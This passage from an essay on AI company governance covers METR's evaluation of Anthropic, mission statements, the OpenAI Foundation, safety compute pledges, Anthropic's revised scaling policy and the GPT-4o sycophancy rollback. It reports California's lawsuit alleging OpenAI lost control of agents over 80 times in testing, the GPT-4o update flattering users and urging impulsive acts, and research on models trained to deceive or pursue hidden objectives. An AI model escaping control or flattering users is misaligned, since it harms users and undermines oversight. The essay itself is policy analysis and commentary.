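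But the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The spillover argument therefore applies to evaluation too, since a detailed account of how a company improves its models would help competitors improve theirs.

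Readers must therefore trust METR, and some don't. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, so it depends on the company more for access than for money. In an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that it had audited anyone or meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

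The legitimacy argument applies here too, because a company can look careful by admitting evaluators and then ignoring their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

A committee of the British House of Commons has asked Anthropic to let it see what METR saw. On December 4, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf to provide the redacted material, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied for the committee that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic says it is worried that the information could help other developers. That is a good reason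 not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from legislators who would read it in confidence.

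## What a mission to benefit humanity commits a company to

Anthropic and the British committee could both appeal to the good of humanity in their dispute over METR's evidence. A company's commitments under a mission to benefit humanity therefore depend on how people interpret the mission and who can go to court over it.

### The mission texts

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, compares the missions and legal structures of three leading AI companies. The missions are very similar, but the rules behind them differ.

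| Company | Mission | What it names | What prevails in a conflict with profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Benefits | The mission, but only in decisions on safety and security |
| Anthropic | "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Benefits, with a hint of risk in "responsibly" | Neither, because directors must balance the two |
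| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Benefits, with the same hint of risk | No special rule, because its parent company is an ordinary for-profit corporation |

None of these sentences mentions a danger. Anthropic's wording in the table comes from its certificate of incorporation, and the company is more direct about risk elsewhere. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes its filings for a stock market listing, in which the company wrote that it strives to "help bring humanity safely into an era" in which AI has enormous influence. This describes the mission more as getting through a dangerous transition than as distributing benefits.

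OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of the principles behind its mission, covers both the benefits and the risks of AGI. It commits the company to using its influence so that AGI benefits everyone, avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

The rules in the last column settle conflicts between the mission and profit, but not between benefits and risks. An OpenAI director who must ignore shareholders when judging a release still has to decide whether the good it would do some people outweighs the harm it might do others. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in. He can also imagine periods when the company has to give up some "empowerment," meaning people's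 freedom to use AI as they like, for more resilience, but he doesn't say how much it would give up or who would decide.

### Whether OpenAI dropped "safely"

OpenAI's tax forms for 2022, as quoted by The Fletcher School, described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), the tax form for 2024, has only the shorter sentence in the table. Altman signed it in November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI finished restructuring its business. Willison (2026) joked in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the company could now start focusing on financial returns. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all safety language from the statement and that every earlier tax filing had included the word "safely."

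OpenAI dropped "safely" from its tax forms, but this is weak evidence that it changed its mind about safety. It had used the shorter sentence in its Charter seven years earlier, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the same words from the company's articles of incorporation. "Every" also seems too strong, since the goal that Lévesque quotes from OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption doesn't include "safely" either.

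The removal of the phrase about financial return fits a larger change. OpenAI had promised its nonprofit all profits above the caps on investors' returns, but the restructuring ended that arrangement. The mission also lost some of its legal priority. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and advocates that includes Nathan Calvin and a former OpenAI employee, explains that the mission used to come before profit in all of the company's decisions. It now comes first only in decisions about safety and security, and not in decisions about lobbying, for example. Safety is therefore the part of the mission that kept its legal priority, although newspapers linked the restructuring to its disappearance.

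### The promise to stop competing

The Charter also contains an unusual promise to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

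OpenAI planned to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it. *Not For Private Gain* concludes that the mission might in some circumstances require OpenAI not to compete. A mission to build and sell AGI could never require this.

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is hard to apply, because OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to building AGI. Several frontier companies could claim to be the project that everyone else should assist. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, so it planned to stay in a position where the promise would rarely apply.

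The five new principles Altman published in April 2026 did not include this promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes further than Altman's text, which neither mentions nor withdraws the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had required OpenAI's new company to adopt the Charter as a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions." But the company did not put the promise in its certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says the promise would need to be there to be legally binding.

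By June, OpenAI (2026) was saying that the five new principles guided its work. The closest equivalent to the old promise is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't specify what would trigger such collaboration or commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he gave no reason for omitting the old promise.

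### Three ways to read "benefit"

OpenAI's leaders treat preventing harm as part of benefiting people. In their November 30 post for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman wrote that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future, and they gave this as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting superintelligence. On this reading, one mission covers both beneficial deployment and safety research. It makes sense to consider benefits and dangers together, as doctors do with a drug's cures and side effects, because a company would release too much if it considered only the benefits and nothing if it considered only the dangers.

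The mission is hard to apply when safety work and deployment conflict and nobody can measure the benefits of either. Suppose a new model would save 100,000 lives a year by speeding up drug discovery, but could also help someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Six months of extra safety work would delay the cures, and 50,000 people would die as a result. If that work lowers the chance of the pandemic from 0.2% to 0.1%, it saves 100,000 lives on average, and the company should wait. If it lowers the chance only to 0.18%, it saves 20,000 on average, and the company should release the model now. No test can tell 0.1% from 0.18%, so the company can choose the estimate it prefers and still claim to follow its mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about how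 to measure public benefit.

On another reading, the mission is to prevent catastrophe, and the benefits can be left to markets. Hospitals and programmers will pay for AI that helps them, so companies will build it whether or not they care about humanity. Hardly anyone will pay a company to make human extinction less likely, because everybody is protected whether they pay or not. On this view, people who want to do good should work on the problem that markets neglect. *Anthropic's Job Is to Build Better AI* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece on the conservative site Townhall, supports only the part about markets, since it argues that Anthropic shouldn't pursue the "public good" at all.

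Markets also fail to provide some of the benefits. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that some very valuable scientific datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. It notes that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. One project it describes will create open data for testing whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. A drug company that paid for such data would have little reason to share it with competitors, and a stronger model can't replace measurements that nobody has taken.

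This suggests the remaining reading, that AI's benefits won't reach everyone unless somebody makes a separate effort to spread them. It explains why a company might run charitable programmes as well as selling products and studying safety. But some benefits need no such effort. Mahajan and Trefethen note that AI has recently contributed new knowledge in parts of mathematics, where people can check a result without collecting new data. Mathematicians working in those areas need access to a strong model more than they need a grant.

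Even where a separate effort is necessary, a frontier company may not be the right organisation to make it. An ordinary foundation could pay for the drug data, since that takes money and scientists more than a frontier model. The argument shows that beneficial deployment needs its own work, but it is not a strong reason to do that work in the same organisation as safety research.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's pledges

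OpenAI has given much of this job to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

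The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its assets so far. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, less than 0.03% of what it held at the end of the year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the New York Times, says the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but gave no dates. Even if all of the recent $1 billion counted towards that commitment, the Foundation would need almost 17 years to fulfil it at this pace.

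One of the OpenAI Foundation's three programmes, on disease, began in April 2026 with grants for using AI against Alzheimer's. In September it added more than $125 million for public health data, ranging from molecules to epidemiology. The same day, a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina said it had received $40 million to generate data that could make personalised cancer vaccines more effective (ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant* (2026)). These grants pay for early research, so it will probably take years to learn whether they have helped any patients.

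A second programme funds technical work on AI resilience, which means helping society withstand the dangers of AI. Altman gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. He writes that no AI company can prevent that alone, so society needs defences that work against any pathogen. He also wants to use AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. This work is close to safety research, but much of it protects people from every company's models, including those of companies that ignore safety.

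The last programme supports charities and community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., including local news organisations and groups that help people find housing. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI or none.

That freedom answers one of the critics' worries. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the Foundation might favour programmes that teach unemployed people to use ChatGPT, which would bring OpenAI customers. The critics' other worry, which is harder to address, is that the Foundation may be reluctant to fund research that exposes risks in OpenAI's own models. Such research could hurt the company commercially, and the Foundation's wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares.

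The same conflict affects the Foundation's power over the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. But halting an important release could make the Foundation poorer. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain says may bias it towards speed. An independent charity with a varied portfolio would have less to lose from opposing a release, but it would have no power to stop one.

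In November 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who was not on the company's board. In September 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. His appointment gives the Foundation an expert on alignment, and it meets the attorneys general's condition if he stays off the company's board.

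Anthropic has made promises on a similar scale. According to Ortutay, a fund for public benefit is to receive at least 5% of the company's stock, and the founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. These too are promises to share the proceeds of selling AI. They will do the most good if the company's value stays high, so Anthropic's charitable work, like the OpenAI Foundation's, depends on commercial success.

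### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors may put a stated public purpose ahead of higher returns. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how such companies differ from ordinary corporations. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interests.

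This protects directors who want to pursue the mission but doesn't force unwilling directors to do so. TIME reports that shareholders would find it harder to sue Anthropic's board for putting safety ahead of profit, but that the public has no obvious way to sue the board for neglecting its mission. Shareholders would profit most from such neglect. But under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only they could take action if such a company grossly disregarded its purpose, as Not For Private Gain points out.

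Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees gain nothing when the company's shares rise. The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. It chooses three of the seven directors, and ordinary stockholders, among whom the founders hold most of the votes, choose three. The trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis notes that the trust has no say in everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. It can obstruct founders who abandon the mission but may not be able to overrule them.

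The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's mission because they oversee charities. They can act if the Foundation's directors let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They also obtained 20 conditions before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. Those conditions require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and the company must publish a progress report at least once a year, which Delaware doesn't normally require. Officials have more power to enforce safety at OpenAI than at Anthropic, even though OpenAI's mission statement doesn't mention safety and Anthropic's includes the word "responsibly."

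Some campaigners think the conditions are too weak. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement. The coalition said new evidence from Musk's court case against Altman showed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission for profit (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

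Lévesque doubts that any of these structures matters much. Google is an ordinary company, OpenAI has changed its structure twice, and Anthropic has a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three still resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest," mainly because AI costs so much that they must keep raising money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) adds that plans to sell shares to the public increase the pressure.

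AI companies don't always resolve tensions between their mission and their financial interest in favour of the latter. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon's terms although it expected to lose business. But the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic's trust or legal form made the difference, because Amodei and the other founders might have refused without them. The best test would be a case in which the trust stopped the founders from doing something profitable that they wanted to do.

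OpenAI faced a similar test in 2023, when its nonprofit board fired Altman and he returned within days. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) argues that the directors meant to guard OpenAI's mission harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman is still in charge, while the safety-minded directors and several leading safety researchers have left. The directors had the legal power to act, but that wasn't enough once staff and investors sided with Altman. The Foundation's current power to halt a release could fail the same way.

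Going public may help in a less formal way. Gadinis expects investors to ask listed AI companies many questions, and he expects the answers to give everyone more information. He thinks this could help as much as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. But investors mostly ask about things that affect the share price, so they will learn more about a lawsuit than about a small risk of catastrophe.

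### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and of misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The state wants damages and a court order stopping such risky activities.

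Bonta is one of the two officials who oversee OpenAI's charitable mission, but the legal grounds that Barmann describes don't depend on that mission. They are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which also applies to ordinary businesses. Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company without such a mission.

In part of its lawsuit against OpenAI, California accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Such claims are easier to test in court than a mission, because a judge can compare a company's description of its safeguards with its test records but would struggle to decide whether a release benefited all of humanity. Companies may respond by promising less, which would make them harder to sue but wouldn't make anyone safer.

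OpenAI answered that it takes misalignment seriously and that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That objection doesn't address whether OpenAI misled anyone, though it may be a fair one to Bonta's choice of defendant. Since the suit concerns testing, a company without products could face a similar one.

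## Whether commercial pressure takes resources from safety research

California's lawsuit may establish how carefully OpenAI tested its models, but not whether selling products made the company less careful. Many people who want to keep safety research separate from products believe it did. They expect a company with customers and investors to move chips, money and attention away from safety over time. If they are right, such companies would be likely to fail to deliver resources they promised to safety researchers, lose safety staff, and loosen commitments that become expensive. Their remaining safety research would probably shift towards work that helps sell products.

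### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI. It gave its new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years to find one, and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had already secured. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to this. It got a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused.

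The team still published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic's agents worked on in 2026. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. In April 2026, the newsletter Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

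OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%. According to one of Kahn's sources, it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure is consistent with the last of these, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so it never reached a fourth year. OpenAI later said it was upholding the pledge, which it described as covering safety work across the company. But it had originally promised the compute in the same sentence that introduced the team.

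The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI lacked the compute to keep its promise.

It is less clear that products were the reason. Leike blamed them when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account, but they said the compute problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. These accounts don't show who got the chips instead. OpenAI spent heavily on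 research compute in 2024, so capability research may have used many of them. A company without customers would also want to do that research.

### The resignations and OpenAI's later safety teams

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI then told the rest of the roughly 25-person team that it was reassigning them, and Goldman (2024) reported that the company would fold their work into its broader research. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership."

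Other former employees may have had complaints they kept to themselves. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements with a clause that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company or mentioned the clause. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, OpenAI had never used it, and the company was fixing its exit paperwork. Such a clause deters criticism more when the shares are worth more, so a company's commercial success can also make it harder to learn how commercial pressure affects its safety research.

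The two leaders' next moves complicate the case for separation. Sutskever started a company with no products, but Leike went to Anthropic, which sells many, to continue his safety research. He evidently thought that OpenAI had the wrong priorities, but that safety research was still possible at a company with customers.

Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities." They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since then:

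- In September 2024, it announced a mission alignment team to promote its goal of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made its leader "chief futurist."
- In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.
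- The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, that July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes.

The end of OpenAI's mission alignment team is weak evidence about technical safety research, since the team's job was to promote the mission. The merger matters more, but it could help or harm safety. Safety researchers who report to the head of research may have more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, or they may lose the budget and independence they had as a separate department. To tell which, one would need to know how many people and chips OpenAI assigned to safety before and after the merger.

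Tech Brew repeats the New Yorker's account that when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The answer may say something about how the company talked about the subject in early 2026, but it is poor evidence of what its researchers were doing, because by September OpenAI's chief scientist was arguing publicly that confidence in safety should limit how fast the company scales its systems.

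### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a set of if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before it went further. In a passage of the original policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this approach "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the two versions.

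| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Promises a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards |
| Protecting models from theft by governments | A commitment for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate requirement; the next threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
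| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic now promises to delay only when a delay would hurt it relatively little, either because no competitor is close behind or because every close competitor is being equally careful. Even in the first case, the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

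Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had acted slowly and that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models came out before the results did.

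Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. They were unhappy with the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company won't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

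The old promise also had an exception. In the original version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But this clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

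The change closely matches the prediction that companies loosen commitments when they become expensive. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced at what it called reasonable cost, and turned the more demanding ones into recommendations. It argued that no company could meet some of the higher standards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND judged in a report that the strictest level of security for AI models is not currently possible. That is a good reason to expect a pause under the old policy, but it doesn't justify dropping the promise to pause, which existed for exactly such cases.

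Whether commercial pressure caused the decision depends on what counts as commercial. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A nonprofit that thought it had to stay at the frontier to do useful safety research would face the same competition, even if it had no customers. But Anthropic concedes in the new policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals. Such a promise would hardly let reckless rivals overtake Anthropic, so the argument about those rivals doesn't explain why it didn't make one.

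They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's may now follow Anthropic in weakening theirs, but without adding the new reports. Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still ties some commitments to competitors' behaviour. The company can still choose to slow down, but outsiders can no longer cite a general promise that it will.

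OpenAI offers an older and clearer example of an investor weakening a commitment. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Amodei, who then worked there, wanted above all to protect its promise to stop competing with a safer project that was closer to AGI. According to Tech Brew's summary of his notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger under that promise. Amodei now runs a rival company, so his account isn't neutral. If it is accurate, OpenAI gave an investor control over its most unusual safety promise seven years before Altman left the promise out of his new principles.

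### What companies publish about safety

A company can employ many safety researchers and still steer them towards profitable questions. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for this in papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, kept 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorted each into the best-fitting category. They also considered whether each kind of work would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful, because companies keep some research private.

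The biggest category, with 31 papers, was better training from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Another 38 papers were about understanding models' internal workings, making models behave reliably in unusual situations, or testing them for dangerous abilities. The other seven categories had 11 papers between them.

| Research area | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
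|---|---|---|
| Making AI honest | 3 | Yes, significantly |
| Preventing AI from seeking power | 3 | It could make them less useful |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Only by making wider use possible |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Not much |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes, as companies deploy more agents |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Only by making wider use possible |

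Delaney and colleagues expected three of these areas to stay neglected unless governments, charities or universities paid for them. Model organisms of misalignment are simple models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave, much as biologists study a disease in mice. This work could frighten the public and encourage regulation, and a company that knows its products might be unsafe is more likely to lose a negligence case. Multi-agent safety concerns harm from interactions between AI systems, where it may be unclear which company is to blame. Safety by design means looking for new ways to build AI with stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs, and it may take too long to interest a business.

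The table only partly supports the idea of commercial drift. Honest models would be very valuable to customers, yet the companies published only three papers on honesty. They may have kept more of that research secret because it was valuable, in which case the count understates the drift. The count of zero for multi-agent safety is also misleading. DeepMind had a team working on interactions between agents, but its relevant papers fell outside the search, sometimes because the first author worked elsewhere.

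The count is now more than two years old, and at least one of the gaps has narrowed. Anthropic pioneered work on model organisms and has continued it. In a 2025 experiment, its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other teams to find it. Much of the work on safety by design still happens outside the frontier companies, at LawZero and in a £59 million British government programme. Finding out whether companies are neglecting multi-agent safety would require a new count with a better search.

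Other critics think companies neglect the harm their products do after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers mentioned high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion in their titles or abstracts, compared with 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on AI's influence over people's behaviour dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing over such cases.

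The gap of two percentage points is small, but the differences on individual subjects are larger. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, and the universities published 28. The universities published more than twice as many papers on generative AI overall, so accuracy made up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers. On misinformation, the companies published eight papers and the universities 53. Customers will pay for accurate answers, whereas misinformation often harms people who aren't customers. One would expect this pattern if companies study the problems that cost them sales, although the numbers are small and a keyword search will miss some papers.

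Strauss and colleagues blame both commerce and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely but catastrophic dangers that they think draws researchers away from present harms. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction would welcome that shift. Companies may also study harms after release, using data on their users that outsiders lack, but not publish the results because the data could be used against them in court.

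### Organisations with nothing to sell

No one can observe how much safety research OpenAI or Anthropic would do without customers, but universities offer a rough comparison. Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. This is evidence against the claim that selling products reliably reduces safety research. The comparison is imperfect because universities don't train frontier models, so they have less reason to study the dangers, and because concern about AI risk helped motivate the founding of all three leading companies.

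Safe Superintelligence would be a better comparison, but outsiders can't tell how much of its compute goes to safety. A company with no product to sell can also be careless, and could have run the same tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Commercial companies also have much more to spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. One per cent of that is $50 million, well above the roughly $30 million with which LawZero started. Even a safety team with a disappointing share of a rich company's compute may therefore be able to run experiments that an independent group can't afford. If Leike's complaint is justified, his team may still have been better equipped than it would have been at a nonprofit.

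Commercial pressure is likely to grow. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars and will have to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Other sources told Mills that people can work out how to scale AI safely, or that companies may face lawsuits or criminal charges if their products are unsafe. Legal liability gives companies a commercial reason to pay for safety research, but mainly on harms that a court could trace to them.

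Records from inside a single company would be more informative than comparisons between organisations. If managers refused safety researchers' requests for chips more often than other researchers' requests, safety research was losing chips to capability research. If they refused both groups' requests more often just before a product launch, serving customers was taking chips from research in general. METR has already reviewed internal data on compute at Anthropic, so an embedded evaluator could make this comparison if a company allowed it.

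## Whether public release teaches what internal use cannot

A company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales. If the advocates of iterative deployment are right, it also learns less about how the model fails, gives society less time to adapt and avoids outside scrutiny. But it might still get much of the non-commercial benefit of release by testing the model internally or giving a few outsiders access, and either would expose fewer people to a faulty model.

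### What users found in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and other early data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

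OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The automated test results mostly looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the trial users' reaction. It later admitted that the release was "the wrong call."

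Wide release revealed within days the sycophancy that the small trial had missed. Trials can mislead when users like the fault, since someone who has just received a flattering answer may well rate it highly. But OpenAI could have caught this fault earlier. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while, and its testers had noticed something. Most of the remedies it announced don't depend on a public release. They include a sycophancy test, a rule that bad behaviour can block a launch, and an extra trial phase for volunteers.

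Having users also helped cause the problem, because the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI also learned that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This is better evidence for release than the discovery of flattery, because testers can look for flattery once they know it matters, but it is harder for them to guess what people will use a model for. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and no company could recruit a trial group as varied.

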